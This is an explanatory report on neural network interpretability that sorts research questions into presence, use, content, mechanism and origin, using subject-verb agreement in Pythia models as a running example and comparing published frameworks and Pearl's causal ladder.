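# Kinds of questions in neural network interpretability and the tools each requires

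## What it means to ask a question about a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, which are set during training using examples. Interpretability is the field of machine learning that studies what a network has learned and why it produces its outputs. Researchers may ask whether a network contains some piece of information, how it uses that information, or how it learned it during training. A method that answers one of these questions often doesn't answer the others, and many mistaken findings come from treating an answer to one as an answer to another.

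### The parts of a language model

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or part of a word. Almost all current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer first replaces each token with a vector, which is a list of numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Pythia-70m, a very small model from a family released for research, has a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens, vectors of 512 numbers and six layers. Pythia-1b, a larger model from the same family, has vectors of 2,048 numbers and sixteen layers.

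Training sets a network's weights, which then stay the same from one input to the next. Activations are the numbers the network computes at a given layer while processing an input, so they change with the input.

At each token position the model keeps a running total, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to:

*new total = old total + attention output + MLP output*

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that, under this rule, the total after any layer equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added up to that point. A researcher can therefore split the total into the contributions of individual components.

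The attention output comes from attention heads, the only components that move information from one token position to another. A head scores the current position and every earlier one, turns the scores into proportions that sum to one, and combines information from these positions in those proportions. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) gives the example "We were sitting on the river bank", where a high score between "river" and "bank" brings information about the river to the position of "bank" and helps distinguish the word's two senses.

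The second contribution comes from the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a longer one, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and shrinks the result back to the original length. The entries of the longer vector are the neurons that most interpretability papers discuss. Pythia-1b has 8,192 neurons in each layer and 131,072 in all, compared with 128 attention heads. A network can also hold information along a direction, which is a fixed combination of entries that need not match any single neuron. After the last layer, the model compares the total at the final position with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary and gives closer matches higher probabilities.

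### Full access and explanation

Anyone who has the weights can compute all of these numbers exactly, repeat the run without error and change any value along the way. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, observe that other sciences have nothing like this precision, but that networks are still hard to understand. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) repeats a similar remark by Gao and Ganguli that researchers can simulate an artificial network completely, but most would readily admit that they do not understand it.

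Neural networks are hard to understand partly because they are large. According to SBS's *City-Sized Minds* (2026), the weights of a 200-billion-parameter model, printed in 14-point type, would cover about 46 square miles. But size cannot be the only reason, because small models are hard to understand too. Pythia-70m has fewer than 100 million weights, yet the set of components that Solinsky and Pakhomov identified for agreement in one group of long sentences was too complex to draw as a figure.

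A deeper difficulty is that nobody wrote the procedure the network follows. Developers design the training process, but they don't design the abilities that come out of it (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). The resulting procedure can be surprising even for simple arithmetic. One small transformer learned to do modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face) through a Fourier transform, a strategy that researchers recognised only afterwards. Single neurons and attention heads also often respond to several unrelated things. For example, Solinsky and Pakhomov cite a neuron in an image classifier that responds strongly to both lipstick and wild boars.

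According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, an explanation compresses a long record into something shorter that captures its regularities and lets a person predict new cases. A complete list of the multiplications behind one output is accurate, but it is no shorter than the run itself, and to learn what the network does with a second sentence, one has to run the network on that sentence too.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested popular data analysis methods from neuroscience on a simulated chip. The chip was the MOS 6502, which has 3,510 transistors and powered the Apple I and the Commodore 64. They treated three video games as its behaviours, and could measure and alter anything in the simulation. According to *Towards a Cognitive Computational Neuroscience of Auditory Phantom Perceptions* (2020), each method gave results strikingly similar to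 those from brain research, but none showed how the chip works. The experiment shows that researchers can have unlimited access to a system and get plausible-looking results without understanding its mechanism. It does not prove that a neural network is beyond explanation, because it tested only those particular methods, and engineers do understand the 6502.

### The running example and its five questions

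An English verb in the present tense agrees in number with the head of its subject. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the head is "keys", so the verb is "are", even though the noun right before it, "cabinet", is singular. Linguists call a noun like "cabinet" an attractor because it can lead speakers to use the wrong verb form. To test a language model, a researcher gives it "The keys to the cabinet" and compares the probabilities it assigns to "are" and "is".

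Linzen and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, tested LSTMs, a design older than the transformer, on sentences of this type. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) reports that, with four attractors before the verb, the LSTMs trained directly on the agreement task erred only 17.6% of the time, while one trained purely as a language model did much worse than chance. Later work found that BERT, an early transformer, performed almost perfectly on the same task. The example is appealing today because the rule is short and everyone knows the right answer.

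A correct answer alone reveals little about how a model reached it. A model that copies the number of the most recent noun gets "The key to the cabinet is" right by luck. Finlayson, Mueller and colleagues (2021) make this point in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* to explain why sentences with attractors, nouns between the subject and verb that differ in number from the subject, are a better test. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) reviews evidence that transformers still do worse on such sentences and take longer to reach their best performance on them, and raises the possibility that they rely on surface patterns instead of a general rule.

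"How does the model get 'are' right?" therefore needs splitting up. It contains at least five questions:

- The presence question: once the network has processed "The keys to the cabinet", do its activations contain the information that the subject is plural?
- The use question: does the probability of "are" depend on that information, and at which place in the network?
- The content question: what does a given neuron or direction that responds to "keys" stand for, be it plural nouns in general, plural subjects, or perhaps small metal objects?
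- The mechanism question: what operations carry the number of "keys" past "cabinet" and turn it into a higher probability for "are"?
- The origin question: which training data, or what in the training process, gave the network this ability or the internal structure behind it?

Sharkey and colleagues divide interpretability work differently, distinguishing work that starts from a component and looks for its role from work that starts from a role and looks for the component. The content question belongs to the first kind. A researcher who starts with "plural subject" and searches the layers for it is doing the second.

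### Questions, tools and claims

Five families of tools produce most of the evidence. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a property, such as singular or plural, from activations. An intervention changes an internal value during a run so that the researcher can observe the effects downstream. It might remove a component's contribution (ablation), copy in an activation from another run (activation patching) or add a chosen direction (steering). A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second model that learns to approximate activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. A feature is a direction or subspace of activations that a researcher proposes as a unit of analysis. Circuit discovery searches for a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that might produce a behaviour. Training-data attribution traces an output back to the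 training examples that contributed to it, usually without examining the internal computation.

A question about a neural network is separate from the tool used to answer it and from the claim drawn from the result. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use two terms from statistics to distinguish them. The estimand is the exact quantity that would answer the question, and the estimator is the procedure that approximates that quantity from data. They argue that interpretability methods can succeed locally but fail in deployment because the evidence answers a different question from the one the claim implies.

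Suppose a probe predicts the subject's grammatical number from the activations at "cabinet" almost without error. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) used such probes, which they called diagnostic classifiers, to study agreement. The probe's accuracy supports the claim that a classifier of its type can recover the number from those activations, but not the claim that the network picks "are" because of what the probe found, which would answer the use question. This distinction matters in practice. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that Pythia-70m marks plural nouns with more features than affect the verb when altered.

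Interventions can mislead as well. Solinsky and Pakhomov found a feature in the fifth layer of Pythia-70m that strongly promoted plural verbs whenever they switched it on at the last word of prompts like "The man that the dog sees". The model does not use this feature to make the next verb agree with its subject, "man", even though the intervention made it look that way. When they measured the feature's values without intervening, the values followed the number of "dog" instead. The intervention showed only that the feature can affect the verb, not that it does so in normal operation.

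### What a complete question names

Even when the kind of question is clear, the question remains vague until the researcher specifies the behaviour, the object under study and the range of inputs. Changing any of these can change the answer.

One might measure the behaviour by how often the model prefers the right verb form, or by how strongly it does. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, did both for Pythia-1b. They used pairs such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", and counted a pair as correct only if the model preferred the right form in both. The fully trained model got 94.8% of pairs right, and its errors fell on sentences with an attractor of the opposite number. To measure strength, they averaged the logarithm of the ratio between the right and wrong forms' probabilities. The average was 3.48, which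 in natural logarithms makes the right form about 32 times as probable as the wrong one. Solinsky and Pakhomov warn that testing only "is" and "are" mixes up number with other things those words signal, such as the start of a progressive ("are lying"), so they built a score from 367 pairs of verb forms.

A question about a network may concern a neuron, a direction, an attention head, a circuit or the whole network, and results for one do not carry over to another. Yao and colleagues copied activations from one sentence of a pair into the other and measured how far the verb preference moved, as a percentage of the effect of changing the subject noun itself. Copying the output of one attention head in layer 13 gave 68%, and copying a circuit of that head plus 18 neurons gave 83%. "The part of the network that handles agreement" could refer to either the head or the circuit, though neither produces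 the full effect. Results can also differ between networks. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that removing a plural feature from a plural noun shifted the verb more than adding it to a singular noun in Pythia-70m, and for most of the features in the larger Gemma-2-2b. Llama-3.1-8b did not show the same pattern.

The range of inputs is the easiest of the three to leave out. One feature in Solinsky and Pakhomov's study helps produce plural verbs only when other words stand between the subject and the verb, so it would matter for "The keys to the cabinet are" but not for "The keys are". Yao and colleagues found their circuit using sentences with a prepositional phrase, like the running example. It also worked on relative clauses and on sentences from Wikipedia, but failed on templates with an added adverb. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) describes a deliberately wider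 test, with 1,200 prompts in six models ranging from GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) to Qwen2.5 (32 billion). Every prompt pairs the subject with an attractor of the opposite number, half begin with "In the past,", and some have scrambled grammar ("There key near the boxes") so that word position is not a reliable clue.

With all three in place, a use question about the running example can be answered. In the fully trained Pythia-1b, if one head's output at the last word is copied from "The keys to the cabinet" into "The key to the cabinet", how far does the preference move towards a plural verb, on average over 192 pairs built on that pattern? Yao and colleagues' answer is 68%. That figure is not evidence about what the head's output stands for, or about why that head came to have this role during training.

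## How published schemes divide the questions

The five questions above are one way to divide the subject. Philosophers, cognitive scientists and product designers have published others, several of which derive from the work of David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision.

### Marr's three levels

Marr argued in *Vision* (1982) that understanding an information-processing system means studying it at three levels. The computational level covers what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps that turn one into the other. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps.

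The usual illustration is a supermarket cash register. At the computational level, it adds prices. Addition suits the job partly because the total should not depend on the order in which the cashier scans the items. At the algorithmic level, it may store numbers in decimal or binary form and add them digit by digit from the right, though many other procedures would compute the same sum. At the implementation level, the same procedure could run on mechanical wheels, a silicon chip or many other machines.

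For "The keys to the cabinet", the computational level includes the task of predicting the next word and the rule of English that makes "are" a better prediction than "is". Several algorithms would give that result. The model could identify "keys" as the head of the subject and carry its number forward to the verb, or it could copy the number of the first noun in the sentence. A sentence like "Near the cabinets the key is", where the first noun is not the subject, would show which of these it does. The implementation level covers the parts of the model that carry out the algorithm.

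Marr thought the levels were only partly independent. The computational theory depends only on the task, but the choice of algorithm depends on both the theory and the hardware.

### Zednik's what, why, how and where

In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) turned Marr's levels into four questions (what, why, how and where) and matched each to the people who need the answer. The example is a system that estimates the risk of a bank loan. A teller who types in an applicant's details needs to know what the system does with them. The loan officer who acts on the score, the regulator who checks for discrimination and the applicant need to know why the system gives that score, meaning which facts about the applicant it tracks. The engineers who maintain the system need to know how it works and sometimes where.

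| Question | What answers it | Who mainly needs it | Tools | In the running example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What? | The function from inputs to outputs | Operators | Input heatmaps, simplified approximations | "The keys to the cabinet" makes "are" more probable than "is" |
| Why? | The regularity in the world that the function tracks | Decision-makers, regulators, people whose data the system processes | The same tools, if people can recognise what they highlight | English verbs agree with the head of the subject |
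| How? | The intermediate states and the steps between them | Software engineers | Feature detectors, diagnostic classifiers | The steps that carry the number of "keys" past "cabinet" |
| Where? | The hardware that holds the states | Hardware engineers, sometimes regulators and data subjects | Feature detectors, if particular hardware components implement them | The chips that store and process the activations |

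A system can do the right thing for the wrong reason, so the what and why questions need separate answers. Zednik retells a probably apocryphal story about a network that learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy tanks. All the friendly tanks were pictured in sunny weather and the enemy tanks under clouds, and the network sorted them correctly by the weather. A language model that copies the number of the nearest noun is a similar case. An input heatmap marks the parts of the input that contributed most to the output, and for such a model it should highlight "cabinet".

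Zednik discusses two tools for the how question. A feature detector is a unit, or a small group of units, that responds reliably to some feature, is nearly alone in doing so, and has a significant effect on the output. In a study by Bau and colleagues, switching off certain units removed the trees from computer-generated pictures of churches. A diagnostic classifier is a probe. Zednik's example comes from Hupkes and colleagues, who studied networks that evaluate nested arithmetic such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7). After reading the 3, a network that works out the innermost bracket first should hold −1, while one that keeps a running total from left to right, flipping signs where necessary, should hold 6. Both procedures end at −1. The classifiers' outputs fitted the running total better.

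Zednik takes this as evidence of the program the network follows, but adds that a classifier, unlike a feature detector, gives no obvious way to change the network's behaviour. Probe and ablation results therefore both count as answers to "how", although a probe tests whether information is present in the network and an ablation tests whether the network uses it.

Zednik's where question is about physical hardware. It matters, for instance, to investigators recovering data from a crashed self-driving car, or to people who want to know which country's laws cover their data. An interpretability researcher who locates agreement "in layer 13" is describing the network's structure, which for Zednik usually belongs to the how question.

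### Two applications of Marr to language models

*Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) uses subject-verb agreement as one of its examples. At the computational level, a researcher might claim that a model can complete sentences grammatically; at the algorithmic level, that it finds the subject, works out its number and then selects the verb's number; and at the implementation level, that a particular set of neurons encodes the subject's number. The paper recommends that each study state the level of its main claim, and that researchers describe a behaviour carefully before looking for the circuit behind it.

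In 1963 Niko Tinbergen distinguished four questions about an animal's behaviour: what it is for, how it evolved, what mechanism produces it, and how it develops during the animal's life. When researchers adapt these questions to machines, the one about development covers the training data and methods that gave a machine its behaviour, which Marr's three levels do not treat separately.

*Using the Tools of Cognitive Science to Understand Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) gives more weight to the training objective, which it places at the computational level. A language model learns to predict text, so McCoy and colleagues expected it to do better when the correct answer is common in text, even in tasks where frequency should make no difference. They asked GPT-4 to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% when the answer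 was 29. By the same reasoning, a model should make more agreement errors where the correct verb form is an unlikely continuation, and a researcher can test this without looking inside the model.

The two applications place the main interpretability tools at different levels. He and colleagues discuss probes and sparse autoencoders at the algorithmic level, because they show how a network encodes information. Ku and colleagues put both at the implementation level, along with activation patching and circuits. They study the algorithmic level through behaviour, using error patterns, similarity judgements and word associations. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) likewise finds mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations, strongest at the implementation level.

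The disagreement seems to arise because Ku and colleagues sort tools by what they examine, such as units and activations, while He and colleagues sort them by what their results describe. An SAE feature in Pythia-70m that responds to plural nouns is therefore part of the implementation under Ku and colleagues' scheme and part of the algorithm under He and colleagues' scheme.

### Questions from users

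In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) started with what users of AI products might want to know. They compiled a question bank of typical user questions, mainly from the research literature. They surveyed the available explanation methods, used older lists of user questions to work out what each method could answer, and had four other experts review the result. They then tested the bank in interviews with 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM.

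The bank has nine categories, all of which fit the running example. "How" is about the overall logic by which the model picks verb forms. "Why" and "why not" are about a single prediction, here why the model predicted "are" and why it didn't predict "is". "What if" is about the effect of a change, such as starting the sentence with "The key". "How to be that" is about what change would make the model prefer "is", and "how to still be this" is about which changes would leave "are" in place, such as replacing "cabinet" with "cabinets". The last three categories are the training data ("input"), the nature of the output, and performance, which would include how often the model gets agreement right.

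Liao and colleagues matched explanation methods to these categories. For example, a method that scores the parts of one input answers "why" questions. A decision tree that approximates the whole model answers "how" questions and sometimes "why", "why not" and "what if" questions.

The interviews produced 170 user questions, of which 124 (73%) fitted the bank. Liao and colleagues set aside 22 of the other 46 questions as too specific to one product (for example, a request for an article's summary) and used the remaining 24 to add five new kinds of question. No other scheme in this section has been tested like this. But the interviewees all worked at one company and were reporting what they thought users wanted to know.

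Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2024), in *What do algorithms explain?*, used an imaginary user instead. Alice is a curious person whose spam filter, a machine-learning model, has just classified an email as spam. She might ask:

- Why did the filter classify this email as spam?
- How does the filter distinguish spam from other email?
- What distinguishes the emails labelled spam from the rest of the training data?
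- How does the filter work?
- Does it work like another filter that Alice used before?
- Why does its classification differ from Alice's own opinion?
- What distinguishes spam from normal email in general?

The list applies to subject-verb agreement with little change. One could ask why the model ranked "are" above "is" in a particular sentence, how it tells plural subjects from singular ones, whether it works like another model, why its choice differs from that of a speaker who would say "is", or what the English rule is.

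### The argument that only one question has an answer

Renftle and colleagues argue that current explanation algorithms answer only the question of how the filter distinguishes spam from other email. They get there by elimination:

- *Explanation algorithms describe models, and what counts as spam does not depend on any model.* This rules out the general question about spam.
- *Explanation algorithms ignore how a model came about.* An algorithm can score the parts of an email without any information about the filter's training. Renftle and colleagues hold that explaining why the filter classified this email as spam, or how the filter works, requires knowing what data the developers collected, what type of function they chose and how they optimised it. This rules out both questions.
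- *Complex models almost never compute the same function.* With millions of parameters, two models that people create in different ways will practically always differ, and Alice's own way of judging email will differ from the filter's too. This makes both comparison questions trivial.
- *The question about the training data adds nothing new.* One can answer it by training simple models directly, which needs no explanation algorithm, or by extracting simple rules from the complex filter, which amounts to finding out how the filter distinguishes spam.

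They restate the remaining question in general terms, asking how to represent a machine-learning model as a simple function of attributes people understand. Answering it involves two tasks, which they call approximation (finding a simpler function that behaves like the model) and translation (linking the numbers the model uses to terms people know).

The argument works well for methods that treat a model as a function from inputs to outputs, but two of its premises are weak for methods that look inside the network.

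The premise about how models come about depends on an unusual reading of "How does the filter work?" Most people would take the question to be about what happens inside the filter when it processes an email. Renftle and colleagues consider one other reading, but their only answer under it is that the filter is a function from emails to labels. Activation patching gives part of the answer on the ordinary reading and requires no knowledge of the training. The premise is also no longer true of the whole field, since developmental interpretability, as described by He and colleagues, draws conclusions about a network's computations from how it learned them.

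The premise about comparisons fails because two models can work alike with different parameters. Renftle and colleagues themselves note that models with different parameters can represent the same function. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly constant across training and model sizes while the components implementing it changed. It is therefore meaningful to ask whether two models handle agreement in the same way, and the answer is uncertain.

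A further problem with the conclusion is that a simple function can reproduce a network's outputs without revealing how the network computes them. Both procedures for the nested arithmetic above always give the same final answer, so comparing final answers cannot show which one a network uses. Requiring the simple function to match the network's intermediate steps as well would turn the question into the mechanism question. Renftle and colleagues do count methods that link neurons to visible objects or shapes as translation, which covers much of the content question. They do not claim that their list is complete, and they limit their conclusion to the algorithms of the time.

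### Steps from a measurement to a mechanism

Hu and colleagues divide the subject by the inferences a researcher must make. They compare interpretability with neuroscience, where researchers have faced many of the same difficulties, and set out six principles.

Every conclusion depends partly on how the researcher took the measurement. The results of activation patching, for instance, can change with how the researcher alters the input and measures success. In a study of subject-verb agreement, the researcher could count how often the model produces the correct verb, or average how much higher it scores the correct verb than the incorrect one.

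Researchers should treat their choice of neuron, feature, head or circuit as a hypothesis about where the explanation lies. In the prefrontal cortex, scientists could still read out task information after excluding the neurons that individually responded to it. In Pythia-1b, agreement might depend on one attention head, on that head plus 18 neurons, or on something more spread out.

*Use.* Researchers should distinguish information they can decode from information the network uses, which is the difference between the presence and use questions.

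An intervention can show that a component matters without showing what role it plays. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts singing, but permanently damaging it causes only temporary problems, because the sudden silencing also disturbs other circuits. If patching an attention head changes whether the verb is singular or plural, the head may carry the number of the subject, or it may just promote plural verbs. The researcher needs an experiment in which the two accounts predict different results.

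*Organisation.* Once several parts have roles, the researcher must find out how they depend on one another. In mice, a motor area on each side of the brain shows activity that predicts the coming movement. When scientists briefly silenced one side, its activity pattern quickly recovered, but when they silenced both, it had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. Each side could therefore maintain the activity and restore it in the other. For subject-verb agreement, the researcher would need to know whether the 18 neurons receive the subject's number from the head or by some other route.

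*Invariance.* The researcher tests what stays the same across conditions, such as training runs or model sizes, and then reconsiders the choice of object. For example, separately trained SAEs may differ in their individual features, while the subspaces those features occupy stay much the same. The agreement circuit in Pythia-1b failed on sentences with an added adverb, which limits how general an explanation it can support.

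A study can apply some or all of these principles in any order, and the researcher may revisit an earlier choice after a later result. Hu and colleagues therefore do not present the principles as a fixed checklist.

### What a good taxonomy needs

A useful taxonomy of questions has categories that cover the field without overlapping. Readers should also be able to tell which category a question belongs to.

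Marr's levels do poorly on the last of these. Pillow (2024), in *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework*, calls them an "arbitrary and incomplete taxonomy" and gives the example of recurrent neural networks as models of the brain, which could plausibly belong at any of the three levels. Angelou (2025), in *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition*, finds the levels useful for language models but calls them a leaky abstraction, since researchers usually have to choose where one level ends and the next begins, and argue for that choice. The disagreement over sparse autoencoders is an example, since neither side has made a factual mistake.

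*Surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) describes a similar problem in psycholinguistics. Surprisal theory links the effort of reading a word to how unexpected the word is, and researchers usually present it as a computational-level theory. But those who measure unexpectedness with whichever language model best fits human data have also chosen a particular algorithm.

The problem may be worse for neural networks than for cash registers. A cash register's designers chose its number format separately from its wheels or chips. In a trained network, the direction that encodes "plural" is both the representation and the part that holds it. Pillow quotes the neuroscientist Tony Movshon making the similar point that separating the levels makes no sense for anyone who believes that "the connection is the computation".

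The number of levels has also varied. Marr described two in *Representing visual Information* and four in *Visual Information Processing*. Tomaso Poggio, who worked with Marr, later described seven, including learning and evolution. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), on assessing consciousness in AI, splits the implementation level into three. Poggio's addition of learning matters most here because without it the scheme cannot cover the origin question.

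Zednik's questions are easier to tell apart because each has a different kind of answer: a function, a regularity in the world, a sequence of states or a piece of hardware. They are of limited use for interpretability because nearly all research on a network's internals falls under "how".

Liao and colleagues' categories cover users' questions well, but they overlap. One counterfactual example can answer "why", "why not" and "how to be that", and Liao and colleagues combined several categories in their interviews to save time. Most of the answers don't require examining activations, so the question bank does little to separate kinds of internal evidence. Renftle and colleagues say their questions also overlap, since a full answer to how the filter works includes the answer to why it classified the email as spam.

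The principles of Hu and colleagues are the most detailed about a network's internal workings. But measurement and the choice of object affect every other inference, so the principles are not separate categories of question. They also leave out the origin question, since training appears only as a condition across which a mechanism may stay the same.

### Where the five questions come from

This report divides the questions into presence, use, content, mechanism and origin. The division is a working arrangement drawn from these schemes rather than a discovery about networks, and other divisions would serve other purposes. The table shows the nearest match for each question.

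| Question | Marr | Zednik | Liao and colleagues | Renftle and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | Algorithmic | How | None | Partly translation | The "decodable" side of use |
| Use | No separate place | How | None | None | Use |
| Content | Algorithmic or implementation | How | None | Translation | No separate principle |
| Mechanism | Algorithmic and implementation | How | How, in outline | How the filter works, on the ordinary reading | Role and organisation |
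| Origin | None | Partly why | Partly input | Why this email is spam and how the filter works, on their reading | None |

This report splits Zednik's how question into four, because probes, interventions, feature descriptions and circuits support different claims. It merges Hu and colleagues' questions about role and organisation into the mechanism question, because explaining how a model produces "are" requires describing both the operations and the connections between them. It also merges the algorithmic level with the part of the implementation level that concerns a network's own components. Measurement, choice of object and invariance are not separate questions here, because a researcher has to consider them for every question.

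The scheme leaves out questions about whether a model performs well, whether its behaviour suits its task, which chip it runs on, and how it compares with a user's opinion or with the facts about spam. A regulator or a loan applicant may care more about these questions than about anything inside the network.

The five questions do not fully meet the three criteria either. A complete answer to the mechanism question would include answers about use and content. The claim "This neuron detects plural subjects and makes the model choose 'are'" is about both content and use, so a researcher has to split it before testing it.

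You can usually tell which kind a question is from its estimand, the quantity that would answer it. For presence, the estimand is how well a stated class of probes can predict the subject's grammatical number from the activations. For use, it is how much the preference for "are" changes when a researcher alters that information. For origin, it could be how much the preference would differ if the developers had left certain sentences out of the training data. Content and mechanism are harder to reduce to a single quantity because their answers are descriptions that must hold across many inputs and interventions.

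Judea Pearl's ladder of association, intervention and counterfactual ranks claims about any of the five questions by strength, which the arrangement itself does not do.

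## Association, intervention and counterfactual: how strong a claim is

The computer scientist Judea Pearl ranks causal questions on a ladder with three rungs. Association is about what someone can predict from observation alone. Intervention is about what happens when someone changes something. Counterfactuals are about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) reports Pearl's short names for the three as seeing, doing and imagining.

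A survey might show that people who take aspirin report more headaches than people who don't, which is an association. A trial might show that aspirin relieves headaches on average, which is the effect of an intervention. Whether a patient's headache yesterday would have gone away without the pill is a counterfactual question, and neither result answers it.

In *Machine Learning Interpretability*, Karim, Mishra and colleagues (2018) made an early attempt to sort interpretability questions into association, intervention and counterfactual. They argued that the field should be defined by its questions rather than its tools, just as astrophysics is the study of what stars are made of, not the use of spectroscopes. They classed "Which features matter most for the classification?" as an association question. Asking how the output changes if someone forces a feature to a value absent from the data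 was interventional, and asking how the output would have changed if the feature had not occurred was counterfactual.

### The three rungs on the running example

Let *x* be the prompt, *h* an internal value such as one attention head's output at the last word, and *y* the verb.

To test for an association, a researcher runs the model on many prompts without altering anything and checks whether knowing *h* helps to predict the verb:

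*p(y | h) ≠ p(y)*

If it does, the researcher can say that the verb is predictable from the head's output. Similarly, a probe that recovers the subject's grammatical number shows that the number is predictable from what the probe reads. Neither result shows that *h* influences the verb. Another component might carry the grammatical number of "keys" to the verb while *h* holds a copy that no later layer uses, and the correlation would look the same.

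In an intervention, the researcher replaces *h* with a chosen value *h′* and lets the rest of the network run as usual. Pearl marks this with the word "do":

*p(y | do(h := h′))*

Yao and colleagues' patching experiment on Pythia-1b supports the claim that copying one head's output between paired sentences moves the verb preference by 68% of the full effect on average. It does not rule out that other parts of the network could do the same, or show that the result holds for other kinds of sentence.

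A counterfactual is about one run that has already happened, on a prompt *x₀*:

*y[h ← h′](x₀)*

This stands for the output that *x₀* would have produced if *h* had been *h′*. Suppose the model wrongly prefers "are" after "The key to the cabinets". Would it have preferred "is" if the head's output had been the one the head computes for "The key to the cabinet"? The answer supports a claim about that run only. The 68% average cannot answer this question, because the same average could come from a moderate shift in every pair or from complete shifts in some pairs and almost none in the rest. According to *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026), interventional questions are usually about the future effects of a possible change, while counterfactual questions are about how a past event might have gone differently.

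The five questions fall on different rungs, and some can fall on more than one. Decodability, the estimand for presence, is an association. The use question needs an intervention, or a counterfactual if it is about a single sentence. Whether the model would still choose "are" if its training data had contained no attractors is a counterfactual question about the weights, and answering it may require retraining the model.

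### Estimand, interventions and indistinguishable explanations

Joshi and colleagues argue that every interpretability claim should come with its estimand (the target quantity), the class of interventions it covers (changes to the network), and its equivalence class (the set of explanations that the evidence cannot distinguish).

For the patching result, the estimand is the average shift in the preference for "are" over "is", and the intervention copies one head's output between the two sentences of a pair. Other interventions on the same head might give different results. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) mentions setting a neuron to zero and replacing the computation of a group of units with a simpler function. The equivalence class contains at least two explanations, because the head may carry the grammatical number of either the subject or the first noun in the sentence. The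 experiment cannot distinguish these explanations because "keys" is both the subject and the first noun.

An estimand is identifiable if the evidence and the stated assumptions allow only one value for it. A description of a network can be identifiable in a looser sense, when the evidence narrows it down to one equivalence class but not to a single member. What a researcher can find out depends on the available ways of interacting with the object. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up reveal no difference, but a magnet does. Similarly, the earlier test sentence, "Near the cabinets the key is", would distinguish the two accounts of the head.

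Identification can fail even when a method does its job perfectly. An autoencoder has an encoder *r*, which turns an activation *a* into a code, and a decoder *q*, which turns the code back into an activation. Training reduces the reconstruction error:

*‖a − q(r(a))‖²*

Applying any reversible transformation *t* to the code and putting its inverse at the start of the decoder leaves the reconstruction and the error unchanged, because the inverse undoes *t*. The error therefore can't be used to choose between a code that puts "plural" and "subject" on separate units and one that blends them. Sparse autoencoders also penalise codes with many active units, which rules out many of the blends. Joshi and colleagues argue that low error and sparsity still do not guarantee a unique solution.

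Some tasks don't need a unique solution. In their scheme, a two-way classifier can tolerate any affine transformation of the code (a linear remix plus a shift), because it can learn a different boundary to match. Steering requires identifying the right group of related dimensions, but not the individual dimensions within it. Editing a single piece of knowledge requires identifying the individual elements of the code.

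### Claims above their evidence

Joshi and colleagues list three methods whose evidence sits on a lower rung than the counterfactual claims researchers would like to make.

| Method | The claim | What the evidence supports | Rung of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | The learned features correspond to a unique set of concepts | A sparse set of features reconstructs the training activations well | Association |
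| Automatic descriptions of features | The feature stands for the concept in its description | The description predicts when the feature is active on new text | Association |
| Circuit discovery | This circuit is a key mediator of the behaviour | Ablating the circuit changes the behaviour on the tested prompts | Intervention |

The right-hand column is sound, but "counterfactual" is a poor label for some of these claims. The claim that a set of features is unique, for example, is not about what would have happened in one run. A researcher could know the result of every possible change to the run on "The keys to the cabinet" and still have several good ways to divide the activations into features. Joshi and colleagues recognise this elsewhere in the paper when they separate a rung mismatch (the evidence is of too weak a kind) from an identification gap (the evidence is of the right kind but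 fits several answers). They treat the step from "a circuit" to "the circuit" as an identification gap. *What's Your Use Case?* (Reber, Garbacea and Veitch, 2023) similarly splits mechanistic interpretation into smaller claims, each with its own method of evaluation.

Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of how common such mismatches are, using 186 claims from 50 papers. For each claim, they compared the rung of the method with the rung the wording suggests. Of the 185 claims they could score, 99 (53.5%) were worded at a higher rung than their method. The gap was one rung for 76 claims, typically a patching result written up as "the circuit", and two rungs for 23, typically a probing result written up as "encodes". These mismatches were no worse in abstracts than in the rest of the papers.

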